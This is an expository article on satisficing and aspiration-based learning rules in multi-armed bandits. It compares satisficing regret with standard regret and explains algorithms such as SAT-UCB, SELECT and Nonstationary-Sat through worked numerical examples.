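# Satisficing and aspiration-based algorithms in bandits and reinforcement learning

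## Bandits, regret and aspiration levels

A satisficing algorithm is a learning rule that searches for a good enough action and then stays with it, whereas most learning rules keep searching for the best one. Computer scientists study such rules mainly in multi-armed bandits and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. The idea came from economics and psychology, where it began in the 1950s as an account of how people and firms choose when they cannot look at every option.

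### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner has a set of arms, which are actions it can choose repeatedly. Each arm gives a noisy reward whose mean the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Suppose there are three arms with mean rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each reward is either 1 or 0.

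The learner has to explore, because it can only estimate an arm's mean by trying it. It also wants to exploit, which means playing the arm that has done best so far. Every round it spends on one aim is a round lost to the other. Researchers usually score the outcome by standard regret, the total shortfall of the chosen arms' means from the mean of the best arm:

standard regret = T × (mean of the best arm) − (sum of the chosen arms' means over T rounds)

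In the example, each pull of the 0.6 arm adds 0.2 to this total, and each pull of the 0.3 arm adds 0.5. Computing the total requires the true means, which the learner doesn't know, so it is used to analyse algorithms and gives the learner no feedback.

Lai and Robbins proved that a learner that does well on every bandit problem must pull each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least logarithmically with T, which puts a lower bound on its standard regret. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) starts from this result. An arm that looks poor may only have been unlucky, and a learner that never checked it again would, on some problems, stay with the wrong arm for good. A maximizer therefore keeps exploring, but more and more rarely.

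### Where satisficing comes from

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, can work out their consequences and ranks every outcome. Simon's decision maker only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory option he finds. A man selling his house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Simon called the boundary between the two the "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In an appendix he also derived the acceptance price that maximizes the seller's expected proceeds, and pointed out that the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of future offers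 to compute it. He introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 paper that modeled an animal looking for food. Economists replied that search is itself a cost and should stop when more of it is no longer worthwhile, an argument George Stigler worked out in 1961. Simon answered in his 1978 Nobel lecture that this requires the decision maker to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for him.

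### Two meanings of "good enough"

Bandit researchers have since turned Simon's idea into mathematics in two different ways.

An aspiration level can be an absolute number, S. An arm is satisficing if its mean reward is at least S, regardless of the other arms' rewards. S comes from outside the problem. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) give the examples of an operator tuning a cloud service who has promised that 99% of requests will meet a time limit, and a retailer who wants every product in stock 90 to 95% of the time. Neither needs to know how good the best possible setting is.

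The other is a tolerance, D, below the best mean reward. Russo and Van Roy (2018) use this version in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*. The designer has to choose only a distance, not a reward level, but the learner doesn't know the best mean and so doesn't know the cutoff. To accept the 0.6 arm with D = 0.25, it needs some reason to think that no arm has a mean reward above 0.85. Russo and Van Roy supply that reason with a prior, a probability distribution over the arms' possible rewards. They illustrate it with a very long row of arms whose fixed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a million such arms, a learner has at most one chance in a thousand of finding the best one in its first thousand tries, but it can expect to find one within 0.05 of the best in about twenty. This example relies heavily on the prior, which puts the best reward very close to 1 before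 the learner has tried any arm.

The two versions behave differently when the set of arms changes. If the example gains a fourth arm with a mean of 0.95, a learner with S = 0.5 can keep playing the 0.6 arm. With D = 0.25, however, the cutoff rises from 0.55 to 0.7, so the 0.6 arm no longer qualifies.

### Satisficing regret

With an absolute level, the natural score counts only what falls short of it. Feng and colleagues define satisficing regret as

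satisficing regret = sum over rounds of max(S − mean of the chosen arm, 0)

This formula uses the arms' true means, so a single reward below S does not itself add regret. With S = 0.5, the 0.6 arm gives no reward in four rounds out of ten but adds no satisficing regret. For problems where each reward matters, Reverdy and colleagues propose a different target that sets one threshold for the reward and another for how often the reward must reach it.

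The table gives the cost of one pull of each arm.

| Mean of the arm | Standard regret | Satisficing regret, S = 0.5 | Satisficing regret, S = 0.7 | Good enough with D = 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A learner that settles on the 0.6 arm for 10,000 rounds has no satisficing regret in that time and 2,000 of standard regret.

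Because of the cut at zero, good rounds do not offset bad ones. Suppose a learner with S = 0.5 alternates between the 0.3 arm and the 0.8 arm. Its average reward is 0.55, which is above S, but every second round adds 0.2 to its satisficing regret, for a total of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Whether this is the right way to measure performance depends on the application. For the cloud operator, a week of excellent service does not make up for a week in which it broke the promise. But an animal that needs a certain amount of food a day can make up for a poor hour with a rich one, so its daily total is what should be compared with S.

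Russo and Van Roy leave out the cut. Their satisficing regret, which also discounts later rounds, measures the gap to a target of the best mean minus D and lets a surplus offset a shortfall. It therefore differs from their version of standard regret only by a fixed amount that is the same for every learner, so both scores rank learners the same way. Their tolerance affects how they design the learner but not this ranking, which can reverse when the cut is included.

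This is also why low standard regret does not give constant satisficing regret, meaning regret that stays below a fixed bound however long the learner runs. A good maximizer has to keep returning to the 0.3 arm. For the three arms, the Lai–Robbins formula gives roughly 16 pulls of that arm in 10,000 rounds and 24 in a million, so with S = 0.5 the satisficing regret is about 3 and then about 5. These amounts are small and would rarely matter with three arms, but they grow without limit and are the minimum for such a learner. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that ordinary bandit algorithms can incur substantial satisficing regret. The maximizer still has much lower standard regret, about 25 over 10,000 rounds by the same formula, compared with 2,000 for the learner that settled on the 0.6 arm.

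Testing the arms for a while and then committing to one does not stop regret from growing either. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of committing to the 0.3 arm after the tests. Its expected satisficing regret then grows by 0.002 a round, reaching 20 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million. To keep the total constant, a learner must be able to drop a bad arm at any time but become less and less likely to leave a good arm the longer it plays it.

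Knowing S makes this possible. Reverdy and colleagues derived a lower bound for satisficing regret that grows with the logarithm of T, even when several arms qualify, if the learner requires certainty. A few years later, *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) reached the opposite result, that satisficing regret can stay bounded if the learner knows S. The later result looks right. The earlier derivation treats the task as equivalent to a bandit in which the learner must pick the k best arms at once. That task is harder because the learner must find all k arms without being told what mean they have to reach, whereas a satisficer needs only one arm and knows S. As long as that arm's running average stays well above S, the rewards of the other arms don't matter.

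### When the level is out of reach, and when it is close

A problem is realizable if at least one arm meets the aspiration level S. The three-arm problem is realizable for any S up to 0.8. With S = 0.9, even always playing the best arm falls short by 0.1 a round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, so constant satisficing regret is impossible. For such cases, Feng and colleagues return to standard regret and ask the learner to do about as well as a maximizer.

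The learner cannot see which case it is in. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) distinguishes the realizable case, which depends on the true means, from the state in which some arm's observed average is at or above S. Chance can easily make one hold without the other. After ten pulls, the 0.3 arm averages 0.5 or more about 15% of the time, and the 0.6 arm averages less than 0.5 about 17% of the time.

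The difficulty of the problem depends on two distances. The satisficing gap is the distance from S down to the mean of the best arm that falls short of it, and the exceeding gap is the distance from S up to the mean of the best arm. With S = 0.5, the satisficing gap is 0.2 and the exceeding gap is 0.3. When the satisficing gap is small, some bad arm looks almost acceptable. If an arm's mean is δ below S, a learner that judges the arm by its average reward needs on the order of 1/δ² pulls to reject it. Each pull adds δ to the regret, so the total regret is on the order of 1/δ, which grows as the arm gets closer to S. With a continuous range of arms, such as all possible prices for a product, there can be arms at every distance below S, and the satisficing gap shrinks to zero. The exceeding gap usually remains positive, and it measures how much room a learner has to find an arm that exceeds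 S.

Raising S to 0.7 shrinks both gaps to 0.1. Only the 0.8 arm then qualifies, so satisficing coincides with optimizing. The same happens whenever S is above the mean of the second-best arm and no higher than the mean of the best. Shinriki and colleagues call the midpoint between those two means, here 0.7, the "optimal satisfaction level". However, a designer who can set S at that midpoint already knows a good deal about the two means, and a satisficing learner that beats a maximizer under those conditions benefits from that knowledge.

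The choice of score matters as much as the choice of S, and judging a design requires both standard regret and satisficing regret. Shinriki and colleagues report standard regret even for their satisficing learner, so that they can compare satisficers and maximizers on one scale. That is reasonable, but standard regret penalizes a satisficer for doing what it was designed to do. Satisficing regret has the opposite fault, since it gives the same score to a learner that stays on the 0.6 arm and one that finds the 0.8 arm.

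### From arms to policies

In a bandit, a choice doesn't affect which arms are available later or the rewards they give. Many decisions do affect later ones, and a Markov decision process (MDP) models this by adding a state, such as the position on a chessboard or the stock in a warehouse. Each action yields a reward and changes the state from which the learner acts next. The learner needs a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probabilities. The expected return from a state is the average total reward from that state onwards under the policy. An aspiration level can apply to that return just as it applies to the mean of an arm, and a problem is then realizable if some policy reaches it. Simon wrote in 1955 that planning a whole sequence of choices in advance would soon exceed anyone's powers of computation. As a middle way, he suggested that the chooser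 judge each option by its immediate payoff together with the position in which it leaves him.

With three arms, one can calculate by hand what a satisficing learner gains and what it gives up. For existing algorithms, the open questions are how well they perform by either measure, how much reward they give up, and whether any of the results transfer to large trained models, which do not choose from a short list of arms.

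## Algorithms that test actions against a fixed aspiration level

A maximizer can only compare its arms with one another, so it has to keep rechecking those that look poor, which makes its regret grow with log T. UCB1, a standard maximizing rule, plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the learner pulls that arm but grows slowly with the total number of rounds. The bound of an unpulled arm therefore rises until the learner pulls it again, and this continues for as long as the learner runs.

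### Comparing arms with a number that does not move

A learner that knows S can compare each arm with a fixed number instead. Suppose an arm's mean is 0.3 above S. Its average after n pulls may still be below S, but the chance of this falls exponentially with n. If the noise is no more spread out than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is at most exp(−n × 0.3²/2). Adding these chances over every possible n gives at most 2/0.3², or about 22, so the arm's average is expected to be below S at no more than about 22 of its pull counts. By the same calculation, an arm whose mean is 0.2 below S is expected to have an average of S or more at no more than 2/0.2² = 50 pull counts, and neither limit depends on T.

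Bandit theorists first used this idea for a learner that knows the mean of the best arm but not which arm has it. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet showed in 2013 that such a learner can keep its standard regret to the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best means, if it also knows a positive lower bound on Δ. These two numbers let it place a reference value between the mean of the best arm and those of the others. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) point out in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that an aspiration level serves the same purpose, since it separates the arms that are good enough from those that are not. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz showed in 2019 that knowing the best mean is enough by itself, with an extra factor of log(1/Δ) in the regret bound.

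*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* gives a simple rule of this type. The learner pulls every arm once. From then on, it keeps a list of the arms whose average rewards lie within a margin of the known best mean and plays one of them at random. If the list is empty, it plays every arm once and checks again. The margin is √(4 log n / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. Unlike the margin in UCB1, it doesn't grow while the arm goes unpulled, so an arm that drops off the list stays off until the list is empty.

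The rule works poorly when no arm reaches the aspiration level, because the list keeps emptying and the learner keeps cycling through all the arms, good and bad.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Reverdy and colleagues split satisficing into two parts. The first, satisfaction, requires an arm's mean reward to be at least the aspiration level S. The second, sufficiency, requires the learner to believe with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that its arm is satisfying. The learner starts with a prior belief about the arms and updates it with each reward. A designer can include or omit each part, and can apply the objective to the mean reward or to each observed reward, which makes eight possible objectives. One of their motivating cases is a robot that has to find a new way of controlling itself after an actuator fails. Its designers had it look for any control policy above a set performance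 threshold because this was quicker than looking for the best one.

Sufficiency changes how long the learner has to explore. To declare an arm nearly optimal with a chance of error p, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to log(1/p), so cutting the chance of error from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more samples. Reverdy and colleagues found that a learner that accepts some chance of error explores only a finite number of times. They also claimed that a learner that demands certainty explores forever, but later work on constant regret overturned that claim.

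Their bounded regret for the less demanding learner depends partly on how they define regret. As Michel and colleagues describe it, the published measure counts regret only in rounds where the learner's arm is below S and the learner's confidence in that arm is also too low. A learner that is confident in an arm below S therefore incurs no regret for choosing it, but under the satisficing regret used here it would incur regret every time.

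Any rule that explores first and then commits has the same problem, since even a small chance p of committing to a bad arm adds regret proportional to p × T. To keep this regret from growing with T, the designer would have to make p shrink in proportion to 1/T. But exploration takes time proportional to log(1/p), so it would then grow as log T. The regret of explore-then-commit can therefore grow linearly with a small slope or logarithmically, but it can't stay constant. To do better, the learner has to keep testing the arm it has settled on.

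Reverdy and colleagues propose a variant of their earlier maximizing algorithm, UCL, which computes an upper credible limit for each arm from Bayesian beliefs. The maximizing version plays the arm with the highest limit, while the satisficing version may play any arm whose limit is above S. Michel and colleagues compared the two and were surprised to find that the maximizing version had lower satisficing regret. This is probably because a bad arm's upper limit can stay above S for as long as the learner is unsure of that arm. The comparison is imperfect because the original description doesn't specify which eligible arm to play, so Michel and colleagues tried several selection rules and used the one that worked best.

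### Maximizing the chance of a good reward

A similar-sounding objective is to maximize the number of rounds in which the observed reward is above a threshold. Reverdy and Leonard (2014, *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems*) and Abernethy, Amin and Zhu (2016) studied this objective. It is ordinary maximization, because the learner can replace each reward with a 1 if it exceeds the threshold and a 0 if it does not. An arm's new mean is its probability of exceeding the threshold, and the learner has to find the arm with the highest probability.

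Satisficing on the mean and maximizing the chance of exceeding the aspiration level can lead to different choices when some arms are more reliable than others. Suppose the level is 0.5. One arm always gives a reward of 0.55, and another gives 1 in 80% of rounds and nothing otherwise. Both means are above 0.5, so a learner that satisfices on the mean can stay with either arm. If the objective is the chance of exceeding 0.5, only the first arm is acceptable, since it succeeds every time, and each pull of the second adds 0.2 to the regret. With normally distributed rewards, the best arm under this objective is the one whose mean is the most standard deviations above the level. Reverdy and Leonard used this to turn the problem into another bandit with normally distributed rewards, which they solved with UCL. The learner still has to find the best arm, so its regret generally grows with log T.

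### SAT-UCB

Michel and colleagues start with Simple-Sat, which plays the arm with the highest average reward if that average is at least the aspiration level S, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Its satisficing regret is constant if some arm's mean is above S. If every arm's mean is below S, it eventually picks at random nearly all the time, so its standard regret grows linearly.

SAT-UCB is designed to handle both cases. After pulling every arm once, it goes through these checks in each round:

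1. If any arm's average is at least S, play one of those arms.
2. If not, compute the upper confidence bound of every arm. If any of the bounds are at least S, pick one of those arms at random, with equal probability.
3. If every bound is below S, play the arm with the highest bound, as UCB1 would.

When the original algorithm explores, it chooses at random among only the arms that might still be good enough. Later papers describe this step differently. Feng and colleagues say the learner explores the whole set of arms uniformly, which is closer to Simple-Sat. Shinriki and colleagues say only that it explores based on UCB, which fits SAT-UCB+, a simplified version that skips the second check and uses UCB1 when no average reaches S.

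The proof depends on this random choice. Suppose no average reaches S, but the upper bounds of both the best arm and some bad arm do. The learner is then equally likely to play either of them, so in expectation it plays the bad arm no more often than the best one. It can't play the best arm many times in this situation, because each pull makes it less likely that the best arm's average is still below S. If the learner always chose the arm with the highest upper bound, this argument would fail, because a bad arm could have the highest bound for a long time. Michel and colleagues first claimed constant regret for what was essentially SAT-UCB+, but a reviewer found an error in the proof. They still have no proof of constant regret for SAT-UCB+, although it did better than SAT-UCB in their experiments.

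Write g for the exceeding gap. For an arm whose mean is δ below S, the expected number of pulls is at most 1 + 2/δ² + 7/g². The first term is the initial pull, the second covers the rounds in which the arm's average is misleadingly high, and the third covers those in which the best arm looks worse than it is. Since every pull costs δ,

satisficing regret ≤ sum over arms below S of (δ + 2/δ + 7δ/g²).

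If no arm meets the aspiration level S, SAT-UCB's standard regret grows with log T, like UCB1's. The learner has to try every arm whether or not S can be met, but when it can, the learner doesn't have to keep rechecking them indefinitely.

This bound is loose. The first experiment by Michel and colleagues has 20 arms with mean rewards from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and S set to 0.8. For these values the bound is about 2,260. Picking arms at random would add an average of 0.34 to the regret each round, so it would take more than 6,600 rounds to reach that total. The theorem therefore establishes that the regret levels off, but simulations are needed to estimate how soon. Over 100 runs, Michel and colleagues found that the regret of SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+ levelled off while that of UCB1 and both versions of UCL kept growing. When they set S to 1, just above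 the best mean, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because of its random exploration. SAT-UCB+ did better the closer S was to the best mean, and with S very close to 0.95 its standard regret was nearly constant.

### Arms just below the level

The term 2/δ has no upper limit if arms can lie arbitrarily close below S, as they can when the learner is choosing a price. Over T rounds the regret is still limited, because an arm only slightly below S adds little regret per pull. An arm that is δ below S can add at most δT, and its misleading averages can add at most about 2/δ. The worst case is when these two limits are equal, which gives a regret of about √(2T), or 141 after 10,000 rounds. This is for a single arm, and it grows with T, so the worst-case regret is no longer constant.

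One could restrict the learner to a grid of prices, but on a coarse grid every point may fall below S even though some price between the points exceeds it, and the regret then grows linearly. A finer grid makes this less likely but adds more arms just below S. Feng and colleagues also considered a stricter test, in which an arm counts as good enough only if its lower confidence bound (its average minus the margin) is at least S. Using this test in SAT-UCB would make it perform worse, because almost no arm would pass at first and the learner would repeatedly fall back on random exploration.

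### SELECT

SELECT, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues propose, uses the stricter test but finds its candidates in another way. It borrows an ordinary maximizing algorithm, such as UCB1, and works in stages. For a problem with K separate arms, stage i goes as follows:

1. Run the maximizing algorithm from scratch for 4^i rounds, then pick one of those rounds at random. The arm it played in that round becomes the candidate.
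2. Pull the candidate 4^i more times.
3. Keep pulling it as long as its average minus √(4 log n / n) is at least S, where n counts the pulls since the start of step 2. When this lower bound drops below S, begin stage i + 1.

Picking a round at random works because standard regret adds up how far each arm played falls below the best one. If the maximizer has a regret of 60 after 1,024 rounds, an arm drawn at random from those rounds is on average about 0.06 below the best. This gap shrinks in longer runs, so they give better candidates. SELECT therefore doesn't need to try a huge number of arms one by one, and it can exploit any structure the maximizer exploits, such as a smooth relation between price and revenue.

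The second step includes forced pulls because the maximizer may have played the candidate only once or twice. With so few pulls, the margin would be so wide that even an excellent arm would fail at once. An arm whose mean is 0.3 above S needs about 245 pulls before it can be expected to pass, and one whose mean is 0.1 above S needs about 3,230.

In the third step, a candidate below S lasts only about one extra pull on average, no matter how close to S it is, which is how SELECT gets rid of the 2/δ term. SELECT drops an arm unless there is evidence that it is good, whereas SAT-UCB drops an arm when there is evidence that it is bad, which takes a long time to collect if the arm is almost good enough.

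The regret stays constant because late stages add a lot of regret but are unlikely to occur. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each stage can add twice as much regret as the one before. But once the stages are long enough compared with the exceeding gap, the chance that a stage ever ends is at most 1/4. The expected regret from each further stage is then about half that of the previous one, so the total is finite. For K arms, the total is at most on the order of K/g or √(KT), whichever is smaller, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

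Feng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any learner and any exceeding gap g below 1/20, there is a K-arm problem on which the learner's satisficing regret is at least on the order of K/g, provided T is at least K/g². SELECT avoids the 2/δ term, which Michel and colleagues call unavoidable, when S is below the best mean, as it usually will be. The two results are consistent because Michel and colleagues derive their lower bound from problems with a known best mean, in which S equals that mean and the exceeding gap is zero.

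When no action meets S, no candidate keeps passing the test for long, and SELECT runs the maximizer for longer and longer periods. Its standard regret is then on the order of √(KT), about the same as the guarantee for the maximizer it uses, but weaker than SAT-UCB's log T guarantee. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and δ is the satisficing gap.

| Algorithm | Keeps playing an arm while | Satisficing regret, S within reach | Standard regret, S out of reach |
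|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-UCB | its average is at least S | K/δ + K/g² | log T |
| SELECT | its lower confidence bound is at least S | K/g | √(KT) |

SELECT does badly if the best arm is only just above S while all the others are far below. The bad arms are then easy to rule out, but the good one is hard to confirm. A variant, SELECT-BoBW (for "best of both worlds"), also computes the candidate's upper confidence bound during the forced pulls and moves on as soon as the bound falls below S. Its satisficing regret is on the order of K/δ or K/g, whichever is smaller. The three steps also carry over to problems with infinitely many arms, and *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adapts them to learners with limited budgets.

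### The experiments with SELECT

Feng and colleagues first tested SELECT-BoBW, modified to reuse data from earlier stages, on four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and an aspiration level of 0.7. Averaged over 5,000 runs, its satisficing regret barely increased after 2,500 rounds, and the same was true of SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+. The algorithm by Garivier and colleagues took about 6,000 rounds to level off and had the highest regret. The regret of Thompson sampling, a maximizer that samples a mean for each arm from its posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest sample, did not level off. But SELECT had the lowest regret when it used Thompson sampling as its maximizer. With UCB, it did about as well as SAT-UCB and slightly worse than SAT-UCB+. SAT-UCB+ is therefore competitive when there are few arms, even though it is the simplest algorithm in the comparison and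 has no proof of constant regret.

The level in this test favours the satisficing algorithms because it is the "optimal satisfaction level", the midpoint between the two best means. The test of an unreachable level is also easy, since S was 1.5, almost twice the best mean. In that test, SELECT with Thompson sampling had about the same standard regret as Thompson sampling alone, while the regret of Garivier and colleagues' algorithm grew linearly. It is harder to tell whether a level is reachable when it is slightly above the best mean, like the one Michel and colleagues tried.

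SELECT's advantage is clearer with a continuous range of arms. In one test the arms were the numbers from 0 to 1, the mean reward formed a single smooth peak of height 1, and S was 0.3. In another, the arms were the points of a square, S was 0.5, and only about 6% of the square was good enough. SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off after about 500 rounds in both tests, but none of the three algorithms that Feng and colleagues compared it with levelled off in either. However, the exceeding gaps were large, at 0.7 and 0.5, which made the tests easier.

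The avocado study by Feng and colleagues is a simulation based on 52 weeks of sales of organic avocados in the New York region in 2015, when the average weekly price ranged from $1.65 to $2.34. They fitted a straight line to weekly demand, 32,724 − 7,678 × price, with noise that had a standard deviation of 4,100. Each algorithm then chose prices between $0 and $4 in a simulated market that followed this line. They set the aspiration level at a revenue of about $32,800 per period, compared with about $34,900 at the best price of $2.13. Over 1,000 runs, SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off after about 3,000 periods, while the regret of SAT-UCB, SAT-UCB+ and LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses the linear demand, kept growing. When the level was too high to reach, SELECT had slightly lower standard regret than LinUCB and much lower standard regret than the other two.

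This is good evidence that SELECT can use structure that SAT-UCB ignores, but it is weaker evidence about pricing. If the shop changes its price once a week, 3,000 periods are about 58 years. According to the fitted line, any price between about $1.61 and $2.65 meets the aspiration level. Every weekly average price in the data falls in that range, so a shop that kept its old prices would have had no satisficing regret.

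### Rare bad runs

SELECT's regret is constant only on average, and a few runs can go very badly. Feng and colleagues prove that its regret is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of a very large regret falls too slowly as the regret increases. They construct a two-armed problem in which the regret after T rounds reaches T/14 with a probability of at least ¼ × exp(−2(log T)²). This shows that SELECT doesn't meet the formal definition of a light tail, but the lower bound is tiny, about 10^−74 for 10,000 rounds, so simulations are needed to determine whether bad runs matter in practice.

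SELECT-LITE changes SELECT in two ways. The stages get longer more slowly, so a run that reaches a late stage can accumulate less regret there, and the lower confidence bound uses a wider margin. For a chosen parameter ζ between 0 and 1, the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^ζ), up to constants. The expected satisficing regret is still constant, whereas any bandit algorithm with a light-tailed standard regret must give up logarithmic growth of that regret. But the constant is larger. For K arms, SELECT's bound grows like 1/g as the exceeding gap g shrinks, while SELECT-LITE's grows like 1/g^1.4 with ζ = 0.1 and like 1/g^3.9 with ζ = 0.4. When S is out of reach, SELECT-LITE's standard regret is on the order of T^0.55 or T^0.7 for these values of ζ, compared with T^0.5 for SELECT.

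Feng and colleagues ran SELECT and SELECT-LITE 10,000 times each on the same four arms, with 10,000 rounds per run. SELECT-LITE had fewer very bad runs than SELECT with either value of ζ, and its average regret was only slightly higher. The tail of its regret distribution was thinner with ζ = 0.1, although in theory a higher ζ gives more protection in the long run. With ζ = 0.1, the second stage is already long enough to find a good arm, so most runs end after one or two stages and there are fewer chances for a run to go badly.

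### The reward that the learner gives up

As the three-arm example showed, standard regret grows linearly once a learner settles below the best arm, by up to the exceeding gap g in each round. Lowering the aspiration level increases g. This makes learning faster, because the bound K/g shrinks, but it also raises the maximum loss over T rounds, g × T. In the avocado study, a price that just meets the level brings in about $2,070 less per period than the best price, or 6% of revenue.

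How much of this the learner loses depends on which of the good arms it plays. The guarantee for SAT-UCB holds for any choice among the arms whose averages are at least S, so a designer could have it use UCB1 among those arms to keep looking for the best one. This would lower the standard regret in many runs but would not remove the linear growth. If the best arm gives a poor first reward, its average falls below S, and the learner won't return to it as long as another arm has an average of at least S. SELECT's strict test probably also reduces the loss, because early on an arm well above S can pass while one just above it usually fails.

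Neither Michel and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues measured this loss. Both report satisficing regret when the aspiration level is achievable and standard regret only when it is not. In the four-arm test, settling for a good-enough arm lost no reward because the only such arm was also the best.

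## Changing rewards, limited budgets and delayed consequences

SAT-UCB and SELECT have constant satisficing regret in problems where each arm's mean reward stays fixed, the learner can pull any arm any number of times, and a pull has no effect on later rounds. Few real tasks meet all these conditions, and researchers have since dropped them one at a time. If the means can change at unknown times, constant regret is generally impossible. Constant regret is still possible with a limited budget or delayed consequences, but the guarantees are weaker and need extra assumptions.

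### When a good arm goes bad

Suppose a learner settles on an arm whose mean is 0.1 above the aspiration level S, and after 5,000 rounds the mean falls to 0.1 below S. If the learner judges the arm by the average of all its rewards, as SAT-UCB does, that average stays above S until about round 10,000. By then the delay has added 500 to the satisficing regret. Averaging over a long record keeps a run of bad luck from misleading the learner while the arm is stable, but it also makes the learner slow to detect a real change.

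The learner could use only its latest rewards, but it has to choose how many. With a short window it notices a drop quickly but also abandons good arms by mistake. If an arm's mean is 0.3 above S and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the average of w rewards falls below S is at most exp(−w × 0.3²/2). The learner repeats this check every round, so to keep the expected number of false alarms constant as T grows, the chance per check must be about 1/T. That takes about 205 rewards if T is 10,000 and 307 if T is a million, so the window has to grow with log T. When the arm's mean does fall below S, the learner needs a similar number of bad rewards to notice, and each one adds to its regret.

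Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that no learner can avoid this extra regret in general. They divide the T rounds into L segments. Within a segment the means stay fixed and at least one is above S, but the learner doesn't know when a new segment starts. The best achievable satisficing regret is constant with one segment but grows as L log T with two or more. If the learner knew when the changes happened, it could start afresh at each one, and its regret would be on the order of L.

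The proof uses two arms, one with a mean reward h above S and the other h below it, which swap at every change. With three segments, arm 1 is good except during one short window, when arm 2 is good. The window can start at any of n times. A learner that makes few bad pulls must play arm 2 for most of the window and arm 1 otherwise, so its choices reveal where the window was. But if the window lasts only about log n/(16h²) rounds, the rewards carry too little information to locate it among the n positions, and any guess is wrong at least half the time. The learner must therefore make at least log n/(128h²) bad pulls on average. Since n can be almost proportional to T, this bound grows with log T. For more changes, the proof repeats the construction in successive blocks of rounds, which gives the factor of L.

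This argument fails if there is only one change, because two possible times for the change imply different good arms in every round between them, and those rounds may provide plenty of information. For this case, Zhang and colleagues related the information a learner gains to the bad pulls it makes. A learner that is certain which arm is good learns nothing about the change from its next reward. It learns only from pulls that might be bad, and the amount it learns is at most proportional to the probability that they are. Yet any learner's full record of choices and rewards contains enough information to locate the change roughly, an amount on the order of log T, which the learner can only have obtained by making bad pulls.

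The theorem describes how regret grows, but the minimum regret it guarantees is small. With h = 0.3 and a single change, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 2.3 after a billion.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Nonstationary-Sat, whose regret grows at the same rate. It needs to know T and S but not L:

1. While the learner has no preferred arm, it pulls all the arms in turn. For each arm, it averages the latest 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on rewards and gives each average its own margin for uncertainty.
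2. If any of an arm's averages minus its margin is at least S, that arm becomes the preferred arm. The learner discards the arm's old rewards and plays it in every round.
3. If any of the preferred arm's averages plus its margin is below S, the learner drops the arm, discards its rewards and goes back to step 1.

The short windows catch large drops quickly, and the long ones catch small drops. With two arms and T = 10,000, the margin for w rewards is about 8.7/√w. If an arm falls to 0.3 below S, the algorithm then pulls it roughly 1,000 more times before abandoning it, which adds about 300 to the regret. Although the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, they differ by a factor of more than a thousand in this example. The paper has no simulations to show where the regret of a well-tuned version would fall between them.

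Changing rewards probably hurt maximizers more than satisficers, because a maximizer has to keep checking whether another arm has become the best, while a satisficer only has to watch the arm it is already playing. When the benchmark is the best arm in each round, the known regret bounds for maximizers are on the order of √(LT). These bounds aren't exactly comparable to the satisficer's L log T, because they hold for gaps of any size, while L log T treats the distances from S as fixed.

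Even Simple-Sat, the forerunner of SAT-UCB, again has constant satisficing regret, independent of both T and L, if one arm stays above S throughout and no arm that meets S ever falls below it. The means can otherwise change at any time, and arms below S can rise to meet it. Zhang and colleagues leave open which conditions are necessary for constant regret.

The paper's examples of changing tasks are seasonal tastes and surges in demand for ride-hailing, both of which can push an arm's mean below S as easily as above it. If such changes keep coming at a steady rate, L is proportional to T and the regret can grow linearly. L also counts every change in any arm's mean, whether or not the mean crosses S. If the means drift a little in every round, each round is a new segment and the upper bound is no longer useful.

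### When every choice uses up a budget

In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu extend SELECT to problems where each pull also uses a random amount of one or more resources, such as stock, money or computing time. When a resource runs out, the learner can only play a null arm, which gives no reward and uses no resources.

With a budget, the learner may have to mix arms to get a good enough result. Suppose the only real arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit per pull, S is 0.25, and the budget is half a unit per round. Always playing this arm uses up the budget halfway through, and the null arm gives no reward, so neither arm is good enough alone. If the learner instead plays the real arm with probability 0.5 in each round and the null arm otherwise, its mean reward and mean consumption are both 0.5, which meets both requirements. Feng and colleagues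 therefore call a mixture satisficing if its mean reward is at least S and its mean use of each resource is no more than the budget per round. The exceeding gap is now the best mean reward of any mixture that fits the budget, minus S.

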